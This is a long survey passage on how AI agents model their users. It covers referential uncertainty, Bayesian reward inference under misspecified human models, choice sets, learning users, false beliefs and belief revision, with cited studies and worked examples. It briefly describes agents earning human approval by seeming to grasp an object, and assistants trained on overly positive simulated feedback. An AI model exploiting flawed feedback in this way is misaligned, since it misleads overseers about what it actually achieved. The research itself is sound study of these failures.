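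This training improved how well three small language models followed users' preferences, by 27 to 41 percentage points on one measure. Two of the three also got better at answering questions about beliefs and actions, while the third got worse on some of them. The training may also teach the second model to guess when it should ask, because a teacher that can see the user's state has little need to ask about it.

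### Acting on doubt about the user

An agent that doesn't store the user's beliefs can still detect when it is uncertain what the user means. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies this in a puzzle task. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI system which pieces to place. The system sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target, so an instruction like "the pink spiral piece" may match more than one piece.

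When asked for a probability for each piece, GPT-4.1 gave fairly realistic answers. It assigned its chosen piece an average probability of 0.55, and 53% of its choices were right. But the probabilities it used internally to generate its choices averaged 0.97. All the models tested became less certain when instructions were vague. Adding lookalike pieces barely reduced their certainty, even though errors rose sharply. The models often became confident about the wrong lookalike instead of dividing their probability among several.

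The models rarely asked for clarification, even though they were uncertain. With the puzzle shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are from 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models than any of the three. Newer models don't necessarily ask more, since GPT-5.5 came after GPT-5 and asked less often. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well targeted. It asked on 22.3% of the turns where the AI system in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11.1% of the turns where that system had chosen correctly.

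In a separate experiment, 210 people judged recorded placements by GPT-4.1 and said whether they would accept them. Each person saw one of five versions. Only 36% of the placements were correct, so the last column, calculated from the others, gives the overall share of good decisions, counting any response except acceptance as right for a wrong placement:

| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Good decisions overall |
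|---|---|---|---|
| original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| description, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

A precise description alone cut acceptance of wrong placements from 78% to 57%. Acceptance fell further, to 36%, when the researchers used the right answers to decide where the system should express doubt, but a real agent doesn't have those answers. When the system expressed doubt based on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 50% of wrong placements and also rejected many correct ones. Someone who rejected every placement would have made good decisions 64% of the time, more often than people did with three of the five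 versions.

The model's probabilities distinguished right choices from wrong ones better than chance across all the recorded turns, but not on the turns used in this experiment. The model triggered an expression of doubt on 42 placements, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all the placements.

A language model can also track its uncertainty about the user explicitly. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant writes down several guesses about what the user needs, such as advice or simply a listener. After each reply from the user, it estimates how likely that reply would be under each guess and uses these estimates to assign probabilities to the guesses. It then favours responses that users with different needs would react to differently. These responses resemble the questions in conditional explanations,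 except that the assistant doesn't have to ask anything directly.

The probabilities are crude because the method averages the evidence over the length of the user's reply instead of adding it up. Suppose one guess fits a 20-word reply better than another by 0.1 in log-probability per word, counting each word as one unit. If the two guesses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would give the better one a probability of 0.88, but this method gives it 0.52. Some caution may be sensible, given how overconfident the internal probabilities were in the puzzle task. The score for telling needs apart gives every guess equal weight, so the probabilities don't enter it directly. The assistant did better than several alternatives in tests, but the users in those tests were also language models.

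What users say can mislead an agent even when the meaning is clear. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 students played a repeated game against AI agents. In each round, both sides could talk before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight fairly small language models (9 to 36 billion parameters), with reasoning turned off, then predicted each student's choice.

In 53 rounds, students said they would make a choice they hadn't yet made in that game. Based on earlier choices alone, the models gave an average probability of 0.13 that the students would do what they said. When the conversation was included, the average rose to 0.69. The students kept their word 40% of the time, so the models went from underestimating to overestimating by about the same amount.

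Reading the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when students kept their word but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they didn't. These effects nearly cancelled out, so accuracy across all rounds with a stated choice rose only from 73% to 74%.

Zhang and colleagues corrected much of this by adding a record of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds. For the 53 rounds, the average prediction fell from 0.69 to 0.40, which matched the students' behaviour. For students who had already broken their word in a game, the predicted chance of cooperation fell from 0.60 to 0.40, still above the actual rate of 0.29. Giving the models the earlier conversations without the outcomes lowered it only to 0.49. The record is a simple explicit model of the user, built from words and actions instead of beliefs, and the language models predicted better with it than from the conversation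 alone.

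## How errors in the human model affect decisions

An agent that acts on someone's behalf needs to know what they want, but people rarely explain it fully. In reward inference, the agent tries to infer a person's goals from their choices. It assumes a rule for how goals and beliefs lead to choices, then looks for the goals that best explain the choices it observes. That rule is part of the human model. If it is wrong, the agent may pursue the wrong goal, which is usually worse than giving an explanation that fails.

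### From choices to goals

The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, or the noisy-choice model, which this time takes rewards instead of costs. A person with goals θ, choosing among the options in a set C, picks option *c* with probability

P(*c* | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(*c*)) / ∑ exp(β r_θ(*c′*)), summing over every option *c′* in C.

r_θ(*c*) is the reward of option *c* for someone with goals θ, and β again sets how consistently the person chooses the best option. Bayes' rule then turns an observed choice into a probability for each possible θ. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formula for demonstrations and for a person's decision to switch a robot off.

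Suppose a commander can send the robot through a left door, which leads to tools, or a right door, which leads to medicine. The commander wants medicine but thinks it is on the left. If medicine is worth 1, tools are worth 0, and β is 2, the commander chooses left with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88.

The robot knows the true layout and assumes that the commander does too. If it initially considers the two goals equally likely, one left choice raises its probability that the commander wants tools to 0.88, and three raise it to 0.998. The robot updates its probability distribution over goals correctly, but each choice makes it more confident in the wrong goal.

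Random errors do less harm than a consistent false belief, which reverses what every choice seems to mean. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studies choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone swaps their choice for the option they rejected. In one of its computer tests, a reward model trained on people's preferences improved the selection of responses by 0.335 points. When the researchers swapped half of the preference labels, the improvement fell to about zero, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

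The robot can limit the damage by treating the commander's beliefs as uncertain. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the commander having the rooms backwards, one left choice raises its probability of "wants tools" to 0.65. Further left choices can't raise it above 0.70, because someone who wants tools and knows the layout behaves exactly like someone who wants medicine and has the layout backwards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes the more general point that many combinations of goals and decision rules fit the same behaviour. At 0.70 the robot still leans toward the wrong goal, but it has good reason to ask the commander what is behind each door.

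### How large the error can get

No human model is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong one leads an agent to infer a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. They measured the error in the goal by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

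The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but for whom the error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible error.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The agent sees a single choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is high. But people with θ below 0.001 might follow the model exactly except in a tiny window around 0.99, where they are about a billion times more likely to pick a number than the model predicts. If the window is a trillionth wide, they pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices. The model is therefore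 nearly right about these people in general, but completely wrong about the one choice the agent saw.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the exact actions in the data and leave similar actions alone. They ruled such cases out with two conditions:

1. Given the person's true decision rule, the data pick out a single best set of reward parameters.
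2. The person's behaviour and the assumed model are both strongly log-concave in those parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount *c*.

The expected squared error in the goal is then at most 2/*c* times the average KL divergence over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence, which measures the error in the human model, halves the limit.

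Hong and colleagues illustrate the second condition with an everyday example. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Many natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The two-room example satisfies both conditions if θ, the extra value that the commander puts on tools, ranges from −1 to 1. The true value is −1, but given enough choices the robot infers 1, so the squared error is 4, the largest possible. The bound is about 7.3, which is above this maximum and so rules nothing out. The result is reassuring about small errors in the human model, but the robot's error here is large because it is wrong about which door the commander thinks leads to the medicine.

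Hong and colleagues also derived a limit for people with false beliefs about what their actions do. The KL divergence is at most

2 |A| R / (1 − γ)² × Δ,

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, γ is the weight on future rewards, and Δ is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what any action leads to. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. A limit this loose is informative only when the person's beliefs are almost right.

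In the experiments, small errors in the human model consistently came with small errors in the inferred goal, which was a more encouraging result than the formulas gave. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated players misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to play.

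Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The agent had to infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. For the agent's model of the player, they mixed this program in growing proportions into a near-optimal player. The agent located the pad more accurately as the mixture came closer to the imitation.

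This result supports the researchers' view that better human models lead to better inferences, but their test made improvement easy. They already had a model of the true human, or a stand-in for one, and moved the assumed model straight toward it. A developer without such a model may correct for one bias but leave in place another that had been offsetting it, which could make the inferences worse. The goal to be inferred was also a single number, so there were few ways to get it wrong.

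*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a chosen threshold. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under the noisy-choice model, a reward inferred with the wrong value of β still ranks courses of action in the right order. In a version of the two-room example where the commander knows the layout, a robot that assumed β = 1 when the true value was 2 would think the commander cared twice as much about the difference, but it would still fetch the medicine. Errors about what people believe are therefore a greater concern for developers than errors about how noisy people's choices are.

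Researchers interpret these results in opposite ways. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites the work of Hong and colleagues as evidence that inference can be "highly brittle" when the model is wrong, whereas Hong and colleagues were optimistic. Both interpretations fit the theorems, but they differ on how far real people are from the models. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and learning the link between behaviour and reward directly. A program could then learn that commanders who go left want medicine, though this inference holds only if the next commander makes the same mistake.

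### Options the user never considered

The set C in the formula is another assumption about the user. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and who never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they compared the two concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices. If C contained only the pack they saw, the robot would learn nothing from the purchase, because the formula gives a single option a probability of 1 whatever the shopper wants.

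To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across a grid with patches of lava. They randomly varied which routes the person could choose and which ones the robot thought they could choose. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped. Each row covers 24 trials:

| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot thought they could choose | Average regret |
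|---|---|---|
| yes | only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| yes | all the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
| yes | some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| no | all the real ones and some others | 0.23 |
| no | some of the real ones and some others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, the worst of which was 24.7. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

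The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would make the same choice from either set of options, exchanging the true set and the assumed set reverses the sign of the regret. The average is therefore zero if every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. That condition seems doubtful outside a simulation, since developers who can see all the options probably overestimate what users notice more often than they underestimate it.

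Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err toward assuming the person had too many options, which makes the robot more likely to consider an option worse than the one the person chose. This protects against the disasters in the last row, but assuming too many options also caused the mistake about the peanuts and the harm in their one test of a realistic bias. In that test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also rejected a route that ended elsewhere, and the regret was 0.67.

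Economists who study consumer choice have the same problem. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) treats the options a person has chosen before as the ones they consider. If a shopper has only ever bought the flashy pack, that set has one member, and the robot rightly learns nothing from the next purchase. The method needs a record of past choices, which an agent does not have for a new user.

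### Users who are still learning what they want

The noisy-choice model also assumes that people know how much they will like each option. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its game has four levers, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests a lever, the robot decides which one to pull, and only the person sees whether it pays out.

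Chan and colleagues trained a robot to help one kind of simulated learner, then paired it with others. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no robot:

| How the person really learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes "best so far" | Robot assumes a near-optimal learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usually picks the lever that has paid best so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
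| stays after a win, switches after a loss | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| picks each lever as often as it seems likely to be best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| favours levers that might turn out well | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| learns near-optimally | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed people learned by "best so far" helped all four imperfect learners, but people who really learned that way benefited only when the robot had the right model of them. Chan and colleagues write that training for the near-optimal learner "hurts performance across the board", though their figures include one gain, of 0.74. The robot still helped in 9 of the 16 combinations of an imperfect learner and a wrong model of how that person learns, including some combinations that the table omits.

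For "best so far" learners, the most damaging assumption was that they already knew what they wanted. With that assumption, the robot's estimate of the payouts after five suggestions was worse than its starting guess for three of the five kinds of learner. If the robot always pulls the lever the person has suggested most often, and the person always suggests the one that has paid best so far, they may also settle on a poor lever and never try the better one again.

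How well a robot can help someone depends partly on how much their choices reveal. A person who sticks with a lever after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, but each new suggestion they make shows the robot whether the last pull won. When the robot modeled this strategy correctly, the pair lost 3.5 points compared with always pulling the best lever, close to the 3.2 lost by the best learner playing alone. Every learner in the study was a program, so these figures don't show which assumption would be safest with real people.

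A follow-up paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026), studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not their rewards, including in tasks where each action changes the situation. Its first results assume only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks toward zero. Under this assumption, the observer can do well by treating the learner's most recent action as the best one. But no method can reliably infer how much the learner values the other actions, because for any method there is some learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

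A robot in this position would know which corridor the commander prefers but not which one they would want if that corridor were blocked. The observer can recover more if the learner follows the noisy-choice rule and the learner's reward estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can then infer each action's value, up to a constant, from how often the learner picks it, because the learner makes large mistakes less often than small ones. This requires a more specific human model, since the observer has to know β and be right that the learner follows the rule.

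### Users who misunderstand what the agent's actions do

A user's false beliefs can lead to bad outcomes even when the user tells the agent what to maximize instead of leaving it to infer this. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) show this in *Expectation Alignment* with an agent that can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. To get the safe outcome, the supervisor writes a reward function that makes the agent press the button they think is safe. The agent maximizes that reward and ends up in the unsafe state.

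They prove that in some cases like this, no reward function leads to the right outcome both under the supervisor's beliefs and in reality. It therefore makes no sense for the agent to search for the supervisor's one "true" reward function. The supervisor's expectation that the agent will reach some states and avoid others does carry over from one model to the other.

The example depends on how the paper defines rewards. A reward is attached to an action taken in a state, and the agent takes no action once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the button presses. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. The theorem is still relevant because Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often build their preferred way of doing a task into the reward, as well as the result they want.

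Their method works backwards from the reward function to the expectations behind it:

1. Find all the best plans under the user's beliefs and the reward they wrote.
2. List the states that every such plan visits, which the user may want the agent to reach.
3. List the states that no such plan visits, which the user may want the agent to avoid.
4. Look for a real plan that respects both lists, and ask the user about any state that gets in the way.

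In five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, Mechergui and Sreedharan's method asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an older method, which looks for a single reward function and asks no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that their method violates none, but they assume that the agent knows the user's beliefs exactly. If the agent is wrong about those beliefs, it may think that one of the user's best plans passes through a state the user wants to avoid. It would then never ask about that state.

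Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply similar reasoning to feedback. They cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so the viewers approved. If the agent knows that the viewers thought they saw a grasp, it can interpret their approval as approval of grasping, not of hovering in front of the ball.

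In this theory, a person's feedback is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it. If someone gives a score of 1 to a video in which they see only a grasp, grasping is worth 1 to them. The score doesn't show how much they value hovering, because they didn't think the video showed any. The agent can work out the value of every feature only if the person's beliefs about different videos cover enough combinations of features.

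Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback still determines the values. This relaxes the requirement in Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, but the work is theoretical, and the proposal to build such models from large AI models is untested.

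Language-model assistants can face a problem similar to the switched buttons. In an example from *BASIS*, a user asks an assistant to reinstall a software package that they think is missing. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. If the assistant treats the request as the user's goal, it will reinstall the package without fixing the problem. It could instead infer the mistaken belief behind the request and switch to the right environment.

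The agent also has to decide whether a person's false belief is worth responding to. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot should stay silent about a person's mistake until the mistake blocks what they are doing. For example, when David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. This avoids pointless corrections at home, but in a rescue the robot could wait until the commander had already sent someone toward a blocked passage.

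### What a distribution over goals adds

An agent that is uncertain about the user's goal has reason to choose actions that work for several goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that does this. Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions by assuming that they plan sensibly. CLIPS also uses what they say. For each possible goal, it estimates how likely the person's actions and words would be, using a language model for the words. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

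Much of the testing used a puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. The person makes some moves and gives an instruction that is often ambiguous, such as asking for "the red key" when there are three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with several alternatives and with 100 people, each of whom judged 15 of the 30 problems:

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
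|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V (a 2023 model) | 0.29 | 0.39 | not measured |
| people | 0.67 | 0.83 | not measured |

CLIPS's judgements correlated with people's average answers at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the best way to help, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the typical participant's answers.

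The versions that used only words or only actions also kept a distribution over goals, so the table shows the benefit of combining two kinds of evidence, not the benefit of the distribution itself. A direct test of the distribution would compare CLIPS with a version that commits to the most likely goal.

One of the CLIPS problems suggests where a robot that commits to a single goal would fail. A person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two, Door 2 and Door 3. Only Door 3 leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Door 2 leaves the person 4 steps from the green gem and 12 from the blue one, while Door 3 leaves them 6 steps from either. If green has a probability of 0.6, a robot that commits to green unlocks Door 2, and the person then walks 7.2 steps on average, compared with 6 through Door 3. When the probability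 of green is above 0.75, both robots unlock Door 2, so keeping a distribution over goals doesn't help.

An assistant that is part of the scene can also mistake its own behaviour for evidence of what the person wants. If it has not moved yet and treats its inaction as part of the person's plan, it may infer that they want something they can get without help. CLIPS avoids this mistake by updating its distribution only on what the person does and says.

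However, CLIPS still needs a correct model of how people choose. It allows for uncertainty about β but assumes that the person sees the same map as the robot, so it would make the same mistake as the robot in the two-room example. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the general reason: what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole decision rule, including what they would have done with other goals. *AutoToM* (2025) tries to make that rule less rigid with a system that proposes and adjusts its own model of the person. It is unclear how much this would help when the wrong model already fits every choice, as in the two-room example.

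The best evidence on this point comes from a much larger task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained assistants to help people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant kept probabilities for the type of block at each location. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant on each of eight human models. Four of the models compare with real people as follows:

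| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| near-rational, with Boltzmann-style noise | 12.23 | 99% |
| reward-maximizing planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| real people | – | 80% |

All eight assistants used the same method to handle uncertainty about the goal, but those trained on the first two models did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with the other simulated humans. A distribution over goals did not make up for a poor model of how people act. The best assistants were trained on models that combined imitation with planning, even though pure imitation predicted individual actions slightly better. This suggests that a more accurate human model does not always lead to better decisions, since small errors in predicting each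 action can add up to a simulated person who builds at half the normal speed.

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build with an assistant trained on the last of these models. The participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The study did not include assistants trained on the worse human models, so the harm from those models has been shown only with simulated people.

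Developers of language-model assistants now make the same choice when they pick a simulated user to train against. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with different simulators, tested them on real people, and found that the simulator directly affects the resulting assistant. Simulators can also distort the goal an assistant is trained toward. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback. An assistant trained on that feedback could learn to give answers that real users would not accept.

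## When the probability distribution is itself wrong

A probability distribution lets an agent avoid relying entirely on one human model, but the agent has to get the distribution from somewhere. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the agent already has the user's belief base, including its weights, and leave how to acquire it to future work. In the rescue scene, a fixed model of the four uncertain points needs four yes-or-no entries. A distribution over the sixteen possible models needs fifteen probabilities, or four if the points are independent. The distribution rules out less than the fixed model does, but it requires more detailed assumptions about the commander.

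Research on assistance games, in which a person and a robot work toward a goal that only the person knows, often also assumes that both sides know the robot's starting distribution over goals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, this assumption lets the person work out what the robot believes after each move, which few real users could do.

A human-aware agent may assign the wrong starting probabilities to its models of the user, or it may have no model that matches the real user, which is called misspecification. The first problem is often smaller because evidence can correct it. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but that more data generally don't help if none of the candidate models is true.

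### Beliefs outside the vocabulary

Both the 2024 framework and Persona assume that the agent and the user share a vocabulary, or set of basic statements. Suppose the robot's statements are "go east", "the passage is open" and "the ceiling is sound". Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. Persona starts by treating all eight as equally likely, which appears neutral.

But suppose the commander objects to the route because of a possible gas leak. None of the eight worlds includes a statement about gas, so the robot can't represent the leak, even as an unlikely possibility. It will attribute the objection to something it can represent, such as doubts about the ceiling, and may send a photo of the ceiling to reassure the commander. Someone could add a statement about gas, which would double the number of worlds to sixteen, but only if they had thought of gas as a possibility.

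The Persona study could not run into this difficulty, because Tang and colleagues gave participants a fixed list of replies.

### Neither a guesser nor an expert

In a simpler example, the agent can represent the evidence, but none of its candidate user models is correct. A user answers yes-or-no questions and gets 60% right. The agent considers only two kinds of user, a guesser who is right 50% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time, and initially treats them as equally likely.

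Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the expert by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the guesser by 0.5/0.1 = 5. After 20 answers, with the expected 12 right and 8 wrong, the log-odds for the guesser are

8 ln 5 − 12 ln 1.8 ≈ 5.8,

or roughly 340 to 1. After 100 answers the expected log-odds are 29, which is more than four trillion to one. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and neither candidate is true.

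Jewson explains that a misspecified Bayesian model settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. Here the divergence is 0.02 for the guesser and 0.31 for the expert, so the model settles on the guesser. The odds measure only how much better one candidate fits than the other, so they can become very large even if both fit badly.

The closest candidate by this measure isn't always the closest in percentage points. A user who is right 72% of the time is nearer to the expert in percentage points, but the agent would still settle on the guesser because the expert model assigns mistakes a very low probability. The two candidates fit equally well when the user is right about 73% of the time.

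The excessive certainty is more dangerous than predicting 50% when the truth is 60%, which may do little harm. An agent that puts the odds at 340 to 1 has little reason to ask the user anything, and it also reacts slowly to change. If the user studies and starts getting 90% right after 20 earlier answers, the agent would need about 16 new ones, on average, to return to even odds. It would need about 158 if the change came after 200 answers.

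A wrong prior is much easier to overcome. If the user were a guesser but the agent started with odds of 10 to 1 that they were an expert, about five answers would cancel the mistake.

### Why zero is permanent

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by how well that candidate predicts the evidence. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that if the prior is zero, the product is zero whatever the evidence.

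Suppose the robot gives zero probability to the commander knowing that the passage is open, and the commander says, "Take the open passage." The robot has to explain the remark some other way, perhaps as a slip of the tongue. Even a tiny initial probability would allow it to correct this mistake. If it had started at 1%, and the remark were 100 times more likely from a commander who knew than from one who didn't, one remark would raise the probability to about 50% and a second to about 99%.

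A distribution that looks spread out can also assign zero probability to some possibilities. The 2007 paper's example is an urn in which any share of black balls from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 1,000 black balls in a row, the probability that at least 99% of the urn is black is 0.99996. The probability that every ball is black is still zero, because a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to any single point. An agent with such a distribution over a user's accuracy could never conclude that the user makes no mistakes.

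Belief bases with finite weights give a nonzero probability to every world their vocabulary can describe. Persona also avoids zero probabilities, because it starts with equal probabilities and its rating scale excludes 0 and 1. But neither can represent the gas leak, because it is outside their vocabulary.

People don't always update their beliefs as Bayesian reasoners would. Cromwell's rule warns against giving zero probability to anything that could be true, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability from zero. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) describes an experiment with a fixed list of suspects in which participants went from zero to high confidence in a single step in 20% of cases. An agent that models its user as a strict Bayesian would rule out such a change of mind.

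### What people change after an explanation

An explanation changes what the user believes, so the agent also needs to predict those changes. Model reconciliation assumes that the user adds and retracts exactly the beliefs the agent asks them to, but people decide for themselves which beliefs to give up.

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, distinguish expansion (adding beliefs), contraction (removing them) and revision (adding a belief and removing whatever conflicts with it). In an example they adapt, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The person must give up at least one of the old beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM, the dominant formal theory of belief change, uses preferences among beliefs to decide. Almeida and Casals note that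 AGM offers limited guidance on how to obtain those preferences from users, so the agent would have to guess them too.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, tested what people do. In one kind of problem, participants had a rule, such as "worried people find it difficult to concentrate", and a fact, such as that a certain person is worried. They then learned something that contradicted the conclusion. Each participant worked through nine problems in the first study, and the researchers could classify 87–89% of the responses across the three studies:

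| Study | Participants | Task | Revisions broader than the minimal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | explain the contradiction | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | revise the beliefs after reading an explanation | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | the same, with specific cases in place of general rules | 67% |

In the first two studies, the researchers counted changing the fact as minimal and changing the rule as non-minimal, reasoning that a rule carries more information. They acknowledge that this isn't the classical standard, under which giving up either one would be equally valid. The 83% and 86% therefore mainly show that people blamed the rule. In the second study they had good reason to, because the explanations all described exceptions to rules, such as people with effective coping strategies, and participants were told that the source was trustworthy.

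The third study is better evidence that people change more than they need to, because it counted changes. In the two simpler kinds of problem, one change was enough, but participants averaged 2.14 and 2.87. In the hardest kind, where two were enough, they averaged 3.81. Some of the extra changes are sensible, because someone who accepts that coping strategies help one worried person has a reason to doubt the same rule for others.

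In the earlier belief base, the commander believes that the ceiling has fallen and that a fallen ceiling means a closed passage, both with weight 2. If the commander accepts that the passage is open, an agent using this belief base would predict that they are equally likely (0.5 each) to keep the fact and drop the rule or to do the reverse. To match the 83% from the first study, the fact would need a weight about 1.6 higher than the rule. A developer could make that correction, but only after learning from people which beliefs they tend to keep.

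An explanation can also affect beliefs that the robot didn't mention. Suppose the commander thinks three other passages are closed because their ceilings have fallen too. If hearing about the first passage makes the commander doubt the rule, the commander also has reason to doubt that the other three are closed. A robot that only added its message to the old model would still expect the commander to avoid those passages, and might use its next explanation to correct a belief that the commander has already abandoned.

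### Leaving room for an unlisted user

One remedy is to reserve some probability for a leftover hypothesis that covers users the agent hasn't described. In the guesser example, this could be a user whose accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis 10% and splits the rest evenly between the guesser and the expert. If exactly 60% of the answers are right, the probabilities change as follows:

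| Answers so far | Guesser | Expert | Leftover hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.48 | under 0.001 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.98 |

At first, the leftover hypothesis becomes less probable relative to the guesser hypothesis. It spreads its predictions across every possible accuracy, so it assigns a lower probability to 12 right answers out of 20, an ordinary result for someone guessing. The leftover hypothesis eventually becomes the more probable of the two, but few conversations last for 200 answers.

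An agent that used only the leftover hypothesis would do better here, estimating the user's accuracy at 59% after 20 answers. This works because accuracy is a single number with a known range. There is no similar way to spread probability over every belief a commander might hold, including those outside the vocabulary.

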